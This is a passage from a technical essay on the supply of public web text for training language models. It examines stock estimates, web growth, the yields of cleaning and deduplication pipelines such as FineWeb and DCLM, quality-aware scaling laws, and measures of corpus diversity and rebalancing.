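In 2024, the blog Educating Silicon separately added up sources and estimated that there are 40 to 90 trillion tokens of usable public text in English and 100 to 200 trillion in all languages. These figures agree well with the 46 and 100 trillion above. They shouldn't be compared with the effective stock of 300 trillion, because they don't count repeated use.

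The English estimate starts with FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and adds 30 to 75 trillion for web pages that Common Crawl has missed. For sources outside the web, the blog estimates 21 trillion tokens for every distinct book ever published, 1 trillion for all academic articles and 0.8 trillion for public code.

Most of the total therefore depends on the web pages missing from Common Crawl, and the author calls the reasoning behind that estimate extremely crude. The post originally assumed that Common Crawl contained most of the useful web, until several readers corrected it. The starting figure also includes FineWeb's duplicates. Replacing it with the 3 to 4 trillion tokens that the blog gives for a fully deduplicated version would lower the English total by about 11 trillion. Both estimates use Common Crawl to describe the rest of the web, so they are not fully independent, and their agreement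 offers only some reassurance about the order of magnitude.

### How far off could the estimate be?

Google only estimates the number of results for a word. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that a search engine often stops looking once it has found enough good results and extrapolates the total from the part of the index it has searched. The estimates also differ between Google's services. Villalobos and colleagues took their counts from Google's interface for programmers, and the ordinary search page showed about half as many results for the same words.

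They consider this the main reason why their estimate is so much higher than earlier ones, but a factor of two doesn't explain the whole difference. The highest estimate that van den Bosch and colleagues obtained between 2006 and 2015 was 49 billion pages, a fifth of 250 billion. Their running count continued on a website, *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (de Kunder, 2025), which gives a minimum of 3.98 billion pages for 15 January 2025. The site stopped receiving data from Google that day, so the last value may be faulty. It is in any case far too low as a measure of the available text, because at 7,000 bytes per page it would mean about 7 trillion tokens of raw text, less than a quarter of what HPLT 3.0 contains after cleaning.

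Better support for the 250 billion comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer asks Pandurang Nayak of Google whether the index had about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak says he doesn't know the specific number, "but maybe". He confirms that the number had fallen during some period and says he knows of no specific change in the previous three years. This is weak confirmation, but Nayak worked on the index, and 400 billion is well within the interval. An index of that size would raise the raw stock to 700 trillion tokens.

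Using Common Crawl as a sample of the indexed web introduces other errors. Because RefinedWeb contains only English, the estimate of the total depends on how much of the web is in English. That share is an estimated 45 per cent based on Common Crawl, but around 20 per cent according to another source cited by Villalobos and colleagues, who calculate that the lower share would make the total 2.25 times larger. Common Crawl also misses PDFs and pages that a browser must run code to assemble, as Educating Silicon notes, so its average page may not be typical.

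The assumed page length may also be too high. Villalobos and colleagues assume 7,000 bytes per page when they estimate the stock, but the 1,000 RefinedWeb pages they sampled to compare tokenizers averaged only about 2,700 characters. One likely reason is that RefinedWeb excludes menus and other boilerplate, which the larger figure includes. If 2,700 bytes is closer to the true average for main text, the raw stock falls to about 170 trillion tokens. The quality adjustment may already account for some of this reduction, so applying both in full could count it twice.

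Longer pages could also inflate the estimated number of pages, because a page with more words is more likely to contain any particular word. This probably contributed to the large error for the New York Times, whose articles averaged 837 words, compared with 478 for the DMOZ pages. The method will overestimate Google's index in the same way if Google counts words in menus that RefinedWeb left out.

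Duplicates are another reason to expect less text. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite earlier research that found about 33 per cent of web pages were duplicates. Villalobos and colleagues count distinct addresses, but two addresses can hold the same text. Their quality adjustment is meant for text that has already been deduplicated, but their model has no separate step for removing copies.

The table applies each correction separately to the simple product of 440 trillion tokens:

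| Change to the calculation | Raw stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|
| None | 440 |
| 400 billion pages in the index | 700 |
| English share of 20 per cent instead of 45 | 980 |
| Half the page count, as on Google's ordinary search page | 220 |
| 2,700 bytes of text per page | 170 |
| One third of pages removed as duplicates | 290 |

All of these values lie inside the published interval, so it seems wide enough to cover any one of these errors, though several errors in the same direction could push the value outside it.

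Existing corpora provide a check on the assumption that 10 to 40 per cent of raw text is usable. If 45 per cent of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens are English, the archive has about 59 trillion English tokens. The usual methods extract a little over 4 trillion distinct tokens from these, a yield of about 7.5 per cent, which is below the assumed range. HPLT 3.0 suggests a higher yield. Its 30 trillion tokens equal 23 per cent of Common Crawl's raw stock, although it also drew on the Internet Archive and used different cleaning methods. At these two yields, 510 trillion raw tokens would provide about 40 and 120 trillion usable tokens. The central figure of 100 trillion is plausible but probably somewhat generous, especially for developers who remove duplicates thoroughly.

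### How fast is the web growing?

A shortage today would matter less if the web were growing quickly. Van den Bosch and colleagues repeated their count almost every day for nearly nine years and found no steady growth in Google's index. Their estimates rose to 49 billion pages in 2011, dropped below 2 billion in November 2014, and returned to about 46 billion by early January 2015. Of 24 changes to its search systems that Google announced in those years, 20 coincided with a sudden jump or drop in the estimates, so the estimates reflect Google's engineering more than how much people were writing.

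Villalobos and colleagues suggest reasons why an index might stay the same size while people keep adding pages. Google may limit the index to control costs, dropping the least useful pages as better ones appear. Nayak's testimony fits this explanation. He told the court that "bigger is not necessarily better, because you might fill it with junk". Google and Common Crawl may also have poor coverage of non-Western countries, where most recent growth in internet use has taken place.

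Another possible reason is link rot, in which pages gradually disappear from their old addresses. Most studies that Villalobos and colleagues cite find that 2 to 16 per cent of links break each year. If the number of live pages is constant, new pages must be replacing the lost ones at about the same rate.

Link rot shrinks the live web, but an archive keeps the pages it has saved. If the indexed web stayed at 510 trillion tokens and new text replaced 10 per cent of it each year, a complete archive would gain 51 trillion raw tokens a year. If 20 per cent of those were usable, the gain would be about 10 trillion tokens. The real gain would be smaller, because many links break when a site moves the same text to a new address.

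For their projections, Villalobos and colleagues assume the stock of tokens grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. The number of internet users grows by about 2 to 4 per cent a year, and so does the amount of text on an average page. Internet traffic grew by 24 per cent in 2016, but most traffic comes from people viewing material, not writing it. Growth above 10 per cent would mean the average user was writing much more each year, but the number of tweets per user, for example, had stayed roughly constant. The range seems reasonable for human writing. The web as a whole may now grow faster because some new pages are generated by language models, a trend the Pew Research Center has tried to measure.

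The stock of public text would take 24 years to grow tenfold even at 10 per cent a year, and 47 years at 5 per cent. When Villalobos and colleagues made their estimate, the datasets used to train language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, fast enough to grow tenfold in less than three years.

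## How much of a crawl survives cleaning, and does a larger corpus mean a worse one?

The stock of public text grows slowly, so a much larger corpus would have to come mostly from pages already online. Cleaning currently removes most of the text on those pages. Developers could get a larger corpus by removing less, but they would be adding text that earlier filters rejected.

### From a web page to training text

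The first step is text extraction. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show a blog post about house prices in Moncton, Canada. Their program keeps 8 of its 27 lines and drops the site menu, a repeated title, the sharing buttons and the copyright notice. Across their test pages, extraction removed 58 per cent of the visible text. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later. On one news page, the widely used extraction program resiliparse returned a list of trending headlines and missed the article itself.

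Common Crawl also publishes ready-made plain text, which contains a lot of boilerplate. In *DataComp-LM*, the paper behind DCLM-Pool and DCLM-Baseline, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared this text with the output of two dedicated extraction programs by training models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens of each. They scored the models with Core, an average over 22 tasks on which random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The ready-made text gave 20.7, and the two programs gave 24.1 and 24.5. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on different benchmarks, with 40.6 per cent for the ready-made text and 44.0 to 44.7 per cent for three extraction programs.

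FineWeb next keeps only pages that a classifier scores at least 0.65 for English. To find rules that would separate good pages from bad ones, Penedo and colleagues then compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same crawl, tested 16 candidate rules and kept three. These remove a page if at most 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22 per cent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 per cent. Penedo and colleagues rejected an older rule from C4 that deletes every line without closing punctuation. It improved one benchmark more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed about 30 per cent of the tokens.

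Deduplication has to find near-copies among billions of pages without comparing every pair. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words, and a hash function turns each sequence into a number. The program records only the smallest number for the page, and repeats this with 112 different hash functions. If two pages share a fraction s of their sequences, each function has a probability s of giving them the same smallest number. The program sorts the 112 results into 14 groups of 8 and treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 results match in at least one group. The probability of that is

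P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 56 per cent for pages that share 70 per cent of their sequences and 98.8 per cent for pages that share 85 per cent.

The last step is usually a classifier that scores the quality of what remains. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus made from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a model that needs much less compute to predict these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. DCLM-Baseline uses fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, and keeps the top 10 per cent of documents. The classifier's examples of good text were sample answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

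### The yield of each step

Penedo and colleagues do not report how much text FineWeb had before the first filters, but DCLM-Pool's 240 trillion tokens, from the same archive, can serve as a rough substitute. If 45 per cent of those tokens are English, the share Villalobos and colleagues give for web pages, FineWeb started with about 108 trillion English tokens. The true amount was somewhat larger, because FineWeb also used crawls from after 2022, which DCLM-Pool lacks.

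| Corpus and step | Left after this step | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| **FineWeb:** extracted text, all languages | About 240 trillion tokens | |
| English text | About 108 trillion | 45% |
| Blocklist and first rules | 36 trillion | 33% |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 56% |
| Further rules | 15 trillion | 75% |
| Educational classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 9% |
| **DCLM:** extracted text, all languages | 240 trillion tokens | |
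| English filter, rules and deduplication | About 38 trillion | 16% |
| Quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 3.8 trillion | 10% |
| **TxT360:** documents that passed the filters | 48.8 billion documents | |
| Removal of exact copies | 40.2 billion | 82% |
| Removal of near-copies across all snapshots | 6.4 billion | 16% |
| Quality filter | About 1.4 billion | 22% |

The figure of 38 trillion for DCLM is also an estimate. It assumes that the documents the classifier keeps are of average length.

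Take 1,000 tokens of extracted text. About 450 of them are in English, and the blocklist and first rules leave 150. Deduplication within snapshots reduces these to 83, and further rules to about 63. The educational classifier keeps about 5. As a product,

0.45 × 0.33 × 0.56 × 0.75 × 0.087 ≈ 0.0054

or roughly half a per cent. For DCLM-Baseline the overall yield is 1.6 per cent.

Yu and colleagues provide a check on the estimated part of this calculation. They took a random sample of 18 million English pages (17.7 billion tokens) from DCLM-Pool and cleaned it in several different ways. FineWeb's rules kept 29 per cent of the tokens, close to the figure of about 25 per cent that the table implies for all the rules together, so the estimate of 108 trillion tokens seems about right.

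Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. In the same experiment, three common sets of rules kept between 29 and 40 per cent. A random sample this small contains few copies of the same page, so nearly all of the loss came from the rules rather than from removing duplicates. The assumption looks reasonable for rule-based cleaning, with the true value near the top of the range, but a strict classifier keeps far less.

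### Deduplicating across all crawls

Penedo and colleagues got a better model by removing duplicates within each of 96 snapshots than by removing them across all 96, the opposite of what they expected. To remove duplicates across snapshots, they started with the newest and worked backwards, deleting any page that resembled one they had already kept. This removed up to 90 per cent of the text from the oldest snapshots. After 350 billion tokens of training, a model that used a sample of the remaining text did little better than one trained on text with all its duplicates, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb. A model trained on text deduplicated within each snapshot matched the one trained on RefinedWeb.

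To find out why, they examined a snapshot from 2013, from which their procedure had kept 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on this text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

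A likely explanation is that good pages stay online longer. Common Crawl saves these pages repeatedly, so deduplicating backwards from the newest snapshot removes them from the old ones and leaves behind pages that soon disappeared. The deliberate repetition in *K2-V2* rests on the same idea. It gives long-lived pages more weight, as FineWeb's method does by accident, but controls how much.

The tests with 350 billion tokens understate the harm of keeping duplicates, because a sample of that size contains far fewer repeats than the whole corpus. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. In a sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, but in a sample of 1 trillion, most documents appeared up to 8 times.

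### Smaller corpora with better scores

FineWeb-Edu is less than a tenth of the size of FineWeb, but models trained on it performed better at the scale tested. After 350 billion tokens, a model with 1.71 billion parameters scored 37 per cent on MMLU with FineWeb-Edu and 33 per cent with FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57 per cent with FineWeb-Edu and 46 per cent with FineWeb. The filter's threshold of 3 was a compromise, because other thresholds gave worse results either on tests of knowledge or on tests such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The filter also favours some topics and styles, so part of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from its similarity to the tests.

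Li and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing among pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. For each method, they trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens.

| Method | Pages it favours | Core score |
|---|---|---|
| No further filter | All that pass the rules | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages that others are likely to link to | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | One from each group with similar content | 27.1 |
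| Classifier using text embeddings | Pages similar to examples of good text | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Pages a language model judges helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages where the right word is often among a small model's best guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | Pages similar to examples of good text | 30.2 |

Three of the seven methods did worse than no filter, so a smaller corpus is not always better. PageRank's poor result is relevant to WebText, whose makers also used links to find good pages.

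The results depended heavily on the examples of good text used to train the classifier. Li and colleagues varied these examples in a larger test, with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, keeping the top 10 per cent of documents each time. Instruction answers and Reddit explanations gave a Core score of 41.0. A mixture like the one OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's data gave 37.5, Wikipedia gave 35.7, and OpenWebText2, the imitation of WebText, gave 34.7. RefinedWeb, with no quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale. By this measure, the pages most like WebText were somewhat worse than ordinary web text filtered with good rules, so being "comparable" to WebText is not a high standard, at least for performance on these tasks.

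Stricter filtering also helped. With the best classifier, keeping the top 20 per cent gave a Core score of 38.7, the top 15 per cent 39.8, and the top 10 per cent 41.0. But the pool for this test held 7.85 trillion uncleaned tokens. At DCLM's overall yield of 1.6 per cent, the strictest setting would still leave about 124 billion tokens, nearly enough for the whole run without repetition, so stricter filtering had almost no downside in this test.

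Li and colleagues also trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, each on 276 billion tokens from one of the two strictly filtered corpora. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3 per cent on MMLU and the one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8 per cent, although DCLM-Baseline is about three times as large. Removing passages that overlapped with MMLU questions did not lower the score of a DCLM-Baseline model. In their longest run, a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, code and mathematics scored 63.7 per cent, close to the 66.2 per cent of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

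Good filtering may also reduce the need for hand-picked sources. When a third of the training text came from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange and code, the Core score rose by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. The result doesn't justify leaving those sources out of a general corpus, because the benchmarks lean towards language understanding, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weaker at code and mathematics.

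### Why the best filter depends on the training budget

The tests that favour strict filters use shorter training runs than large developers do. A 15-trillion-token run would need to go through FineWeb-Edu more than 11 times, and text becomes less useful as it is repeated. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Goyal and others argued in 2024 that the right amount of filtering therefore depends on the compute budget.

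FineWeb-Edu's own results show how close the balance can be. A model trained on it reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, slightly more than FineWeb gave after 350 billion. One token of FineWeb-Edu therefore did the work of about nine tokens of FineWeb. But the filter kept only one token in 11.5, so the whole of FineWeb-Edu would be worth about

9.2 ÷ 11.5 = 0.8

times as much as the whole of FineWeb, if the same rate held for longer runs. That is on a test that suits FineWeb-Edu particularly well. On tests where its advantage is smaller, the filter discards more of the total value.

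Yu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of the effect, because they kept the pool of pages fixed while the training runs grew. They trained models of 400 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on 8.2, 28.8 and 55.9 billion tokens respectively. They tested three sets of rules and four systems that use language models to clean each page: UltraX, ProX-C, DataOrchestra and their own ReScraper.

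| Cleaning method | Tokens kept (billion) | Core, 400M model | Core, 1.4B model | Core, 2.8B model | Passes over the text in the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 3.2 |
| C4's rules | 5.1 | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.2 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 | 7.9 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 7.5 |
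| UltraX | 10.8 | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 | 5.2 |
| ProX-C | 11.8 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 29.7 | 4.7 |
| DataOrchestra | 13.6 | 14.6 | 25.6 | 30.7 | 4.1 |

FineWeb's rules scored 1.4 points higher than uncleaned text in the shortest run, but the two were level in the longest. C4's rules, which keep about as much text as FineWeb's, scored almost 4 points lower than uncleaned text in the longest run. RefinedWeb's rules, which keep more, went from slightly worse than uncleaned text in the shortest run to 2 points better in the longest. Scores from repeated runs of the smallest model had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so small differences in the first column could be due to chance, but the deficit for C4's rules is much harder to explain that way.

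Li and colleagues' results make it less likely that larger models simply need different text, whatever the amount of repetition. They enlarged the pool of pages in step with the training run, so a given filter led to about the same amount of repetition at every model size. The ranking of ten methods then barely changed with size. Scores at 2.8 billion parameters correlated at 0.98 with scores at 6.9 billion, and even scores at 400 million correlated at 0.84. Rankings are unstable when the supply of pages is fixed, and this contrast points to repetition as the main cause of the instability.

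Developers of very large runs are in the second situation, since they have already used most of Common Crawl. Nvidia built Nemotron-CC for such runs. Gowtham and colleagues describe how Nvidia combined several classifiers to sort pages into quality levels. Different classifiers favour different pages, so a combination can accept good pages that a single classifier would miss. If two classifiers each accept 10 per cent of pages and agree on half of them, together they accept 15 per cent. Nvidia also found that exempting highly rated pages from the older rules increased the yield without lowering benchmark scores. Even without its rephrased text, Nemotron-CC is somewhat larger than DCLM-Baseline, although Nvidia removed duplicates more thoroughly.

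### Adding quality to the scaling law

A scaling law with a term for quality could in principle tell developers when additional text is worth having. *Scaling Laws Revisited* proposes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

where Q is 1 for a clean corpus and falls towards 0 as the share of corrupted text rises. This means that D tokens of quality Q are worth as much as D × Q^k clean tokens, with k = γ/β. The paper derives a k of about 1 for one simple kind of noise and about 2 for another, in which some of the answers a model learns from are randomly wrong.

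Suppose a developer has a clean corpus and adds nine times as much text of quality q. The average quality of the enlarged corpus is (1 + 9q)/10, so compared with the original it is worth

10 × ((1 + 9q)/10)^k

If the added text is half as good as the original, this makes a tenfold increase in tokens worth a 5.5-fold increase in clean text when k is 1 and a 3.0-fold increase when k is 2. Adding text of any quality above zero helps when k is 1, but when k is 2 the added text must have a quality of at least 0.24, or the enlarged corpus is worth less than the original.

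In the paper's experiments, the value of the data fell less than proportionally with quality, so k was below 1. This cannot hold for very poor text, because with a k of 0.5 and a q of zero, adding nine parts of pure noise to one part of the original corpus would make it about three times as valuable. The formula is an approximation for Q near 1, and random corruption is also a poor model of the pages that filters reject.

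Tests on real web pages suggest that adding some kinds of text makes a model worse. Yu and colleagues put back the pages that ReScraper had deleted, which enlarged the corpus from 7.4 to 9.1 billion tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's Core score fell from 27.3 to 25.0, even though its training involved less repetition. Leaving menus and other boilerplate in the pages nearly doubled the 7.4-billion-token corpus, to 14.1 billion, and lowered the score to 22.8. So a larger corpus can be worse, depending on which rejected text developers put back.

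### How much more text could better cleaning recover?

Most rules keep or drop a whole page, so a useful article can be lost because of a few bad lines. Yu and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which of 5,000 pages were worth keeping. Depending on the rule, the model would have kept 31 to 65 per cent of the pages that the rule dropped. A language model's opinion is weak evidence about training value, but the results of the editing systems support the same conclusion.

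*UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to edit pages line by line. The model can keep or delete the whole page, remove a range of lines, replace a phrase or insert a line. It writes only a short list of edits, which an ordinary program carries out, so it doesn't have to reproduce the page. To train it, Zhao and colleagues had a larger model rewrite sample pages and then converted the differences into lists of edits. They tested the method on five existing corpora, including FineWeb, by training models of about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. UltraX had the highest average score on all five, with relative gains of more than 2 per cent on several.

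These gains are modest, but the effect on the amount of text kept is larger. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, UltraX kept 2.1 times as many tokens as FineWeb's rules and scored higher in the two longer runs. ReScraper uses a single model of 0.6 billion parameters to extract and edit text, and it can also rewrite a poorly written page. It kept 1.4 times as much text as FineWeb's rules and had the best score at every size. DataOrchestra kept the most text, 2.6 times as much as FineWeb's rules.

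Even keeping all the text would not increase the corpus tenfold. The uncleaned text is only 3.4 times what FineWeb's rules keep and 2.5 times what RefinedWeb's keep. If the same ratios apply to the 4.4 trillion tokens of distinct English web text in TxT360, the editing systems would raise the total to between 5 and 12 trillion, and the limit would be 15 trillion. That limit applies to text from a single extraction program. Yu and colleagues mention other work from 2026 in which combining the output of several programs gave far more usable text than the best one alone.

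Editing takes much more computing than applying rules, though large developers could do it. ReScraper took 494 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips to process the 17.7 billion tokens in the test. At that rate, the 108 trillion English tokens in DCLM-Pool would take about 3 million hours, or less if developers removed duplicates first. At the speed of Li and colleagues' training runs, a compute-optimal run on 15 trillion tokens would take about 45 million hours on the similar H100, so editing the whole pool would add about 7 per cent to the computing time.

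## Does variety grow with size?

Better cleaning could recover a few times more text from Common Crawl, but the recovered pages are useful only if they add something the corpus lacks. A larger sample of the web nearly always contains more distinct words, sites and subjects. Its text may be spread no more evenly over them, because a corpus that grows by adding more of the same mixture keeps the same proportions. Most measures of diversity describe proportions, so they can stay the same while a corpus grows tenfold.

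### How researchers measure variety

One approach is to sort documents into categories and compare the shares. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics, such as health or games, and one of 24 formats, such as news article, product page or tutorial. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B label 100,000 pages, trained much smaller classifiers to imitate it, and ran these on 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. Topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 (0 means unrelated and 1 means each determines the other). A corpus could therefore cover every topic and still consist mostly of product pages.

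Entropy turns a set of shares into a single number. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the categories, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and 2^H is the effective number of categories. Four topics with equal shares give an effective number of 4. If one topic has 85 per cent of the text and the other three have 5 per cent each, the effective number is 1.8.

Sorting pages into categories doesn't show how the mix of pages within each category changes. WebOrganizer counts mathematics as part of science and technology, so a corpus could lose all its mathematics and keep the same score if other science pages replaced it. WebOrganizer also has no category for dialect, and Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture misspellings or factual errors.

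A second approach measures variety without categories. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. The Vendi score compares every document in a sample with every other and converts the table of similarities into an effective number of different documents. (It divides the table by the number of documents, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues.) A sample of 50 documents made up of ten copies each of five unrelated ones scores 5. The diversity coefficient represents each of many random batches of text by numbers that describe how a fixed language model responds to it, then averages the distance between pairs of batches. Because it is an average, taking a larger random sample of the same corpus should not change it much, and a few rare subjects hardly affect it.

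Both scores depend on which differences between texts the underlying model captures. Wettig and colleagues grouped their 200 billion tokens into 24 clusters by embedding, and the clusters matched topics far better than formats (0.46 against 0.13 on the scale above). Using 576 clusters made little difference. A score based on embeddings like these could stay high even as a corpus drifted towards a single format. It could also rise when junk is added, since a page of gibberish resembles nothing else.

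The third approach is to count new words as text is added. An empirical rule called Heaps' law puts the number of distinct words in n words of text at

V = K·n^b

where b is often around 0.5 for English. With that exponent, ten times the text contains about 3.2 times as many distinct words, so the variety of vocabulary grows but each added page contributes less. Typing errors and product codes count as new words, however, while a page with the result of a village election may contain none at all. Counting facts would be more informative, but someone would have to decide what counts as one fact and recognise it in different wordings.

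### Small sources in a growing corpus

Some valuable sources cannot grow along with the crawl. *K2-V2* lists 10.7 billion words from Stack Exchange and 12 billion words of American court opinions, or about 13.4 and 15 billion tokens at 0.8 words per token. If a corpus grows from 1 to 10 trillion tokens while these two sources stay the same size, their combined share falls from about 2.8% to 0.28%.

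| | Stack Exchange | US court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens available | 13.4 billion | 15 billion |
| Share of a corpus of 1 trillion tokens | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Share of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Tokens needed to keep the original share | 134 billion | 150 billion |
| Passes over the source to supply them | 10 | 10 |

K2-V2's training run already repeated some data. Each source makes up a little under 0.5 per cent of a run of about 12 trillion tokens, or close to 60 billion tokens. Reaching that amount would take about four passes over each source, though the true number may be lower because program code and legal citations split into more tokens per word than ordinary prose. Keeping the same shares in a run ten times as long would take about forty passes.

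Training on the same text ten times is less useful than training once on ten times as much new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimate that repeated tokens fall to half the value of new ones after four or five epochs when a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. If each repeated token is worth half a new one, ten passes over Stack Exchange would be equivalent to about 74 billion new tokens, well short of the 134 billion needed. Their estimates come from models of at most 361 million parameters trained repeatedly on their whole corpus. Repeating a small source within a large amount of new text is a different case and possibly a worse one, because Chai and Xiong also found that concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer documents raised the loss.

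If developers accept the smaller share instead, the model still trains on every Stack Exchange answer once, but those answers carry less weight in training. A larger crawl also brings in other pages about programming and law. Whether these make up for the dilution depends on their format, since a law firm's advertisement and a court judgment both count as law. This is a reason to track formats as well as topics.

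### What quality filters do to the mix

Filtering changes proportions much faster than growth does. Li and colleagues, who built Meituan's CuraWeb corpus, compared samples of 50 million documents from several corpora. They sorted the documents into 26 broad subjects and 105 narrower ones, and counted distinct n-grams (sequences of n words). Their entropies convert to the following effective numbers.

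| Corpus | Size (trillion tokens) | Effective broad subjects, out of 26 | Effective narrow subjects, out of 105 | Distinct n-grams in the sample (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 13.3 | 44.5 | 3.2 |
| CuraWeb | 2 | 19.6 | 67.4 | 5.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 19.8 | 69.6 | 4.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 20.8 | 70.9 | 4.1 |
| Dolma 3 | 5.9 to 9.3 | 17.0 | 65.5 | 5.7 |
| Common Crawl | | 21.7 | 60.4 | Not given |

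Selecting pages for their usefulness in teaching has clearly narrowed FineWeb-Edu. Its three largest subjects make up 48.2 per cent of its sample, while CuraWeb's top three make up 26.5 per cent. FineWeb-Edu's sample also has 38 per cent fewer distinct n-grams than CuraWeb's, although the two contain almost the same amount of text.

Other filters had milder effects. Compared with Common Crawl, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC lose only one or two effective subjects on the broad scale and gain about ten on the narrow scale, so whether filtering raises or lowers variety can depend on how finely one divides the subjects. The gain may come from filtering out a few very common kinds of page, such as some types of shopping page, which leaves the remaining text spread more evenly across subjects.

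The table shows no consistent link between size and variety. Dolma 3 is several times larger than CuraWeb and less evenly spread, while Nemotron-CC is also larger than CuraWeb but slightly more even. However, all the samples are the same size, so this comparison cannot detect rare subjects that only appear in the full text of a larger corpus.

Wettig and colleagues tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They measured the mix each filter produced, then drew random pages to match it, ignoring quality scores. The random pages gave 84 per cent of the average gain on nine tasks for FineWeb-Edu's filter, but only 35 per cent for DCLM's. Much of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter therefore comes from favouring certain topics and formats, whereas DCLM's filter does more to pick the better pages within each kind. DCLM's filter also keeps more entertainment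 and games pages, comment sections and creative writing.

In the same experiment, the filtered models did better on the benchmarks but worse at predicting text in general. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. On held-out text, it rose from 12.1 for the unfiltered baseline to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's filter and 14.0 with DCLM's. When the researchers copied the filters' proportions instead, it rose only to 12.9 and 12.5, respectively.

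Simple filtering rules can also be strongly biased. One common rule deletes pages with too few alphabetic characters, which is meant to catch garbled text but also removes pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered its threshold from 80 to 26 per cent, relaxed or dropped seven other rules, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this filtering stage. Their version kept 87 per cent of documents, while the traditional rules would have kept about a third.

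The effect of filtering on websites and dialects is harder to see. Wettig and colleagues' 200 billion tokens came from about 14.7 million sites with fewer than 1,000 documents each and only 18,500 larger ones. A filter could remove most of the small sites without changing the shares of topics much. Lucy and others (2024), cited by Wettig and colleagues, used website creators' self-descriptions to measure which regions and occupations filters favour. Similar measurements for dialects would be useful, because a classifier that learns good writing from a narrow set of examples may well give lower scores to other varieties of English.

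### Does rebalancing help?

If filters help partly by changing proportions, developers might do better by choosing the proportions directly. They were already trying this with corpora like the Pile, which came in labelled parts. DoReMi, a 2023 method, set the shares of such parts automatically to lower the loss across all of them. WebOrganizer divides web corpora, which don't come in labelled parts, so that their proportions can be chosen too.

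To choose the shares, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models, each with 50 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens in different random mixtures. They fitted a statistical model to predict a language model's performance on MMLU and HellaSwag from its training mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. They repeated this for topics, formats and embedding clusters. Finally, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens for each method.

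| Training text | Average score on nine tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 51.6 |
| Rebalanced clusters | 53.2 |
| Rebalanced formats | 53.4 |
| Rebalanced topics | 53.7 |
| Rebalanced topics and formats | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter, with rebalancing | 56.2 |
| DCLM's filter | 55.1 |
| DCLM's filter, with rebalancing | 56.1 |

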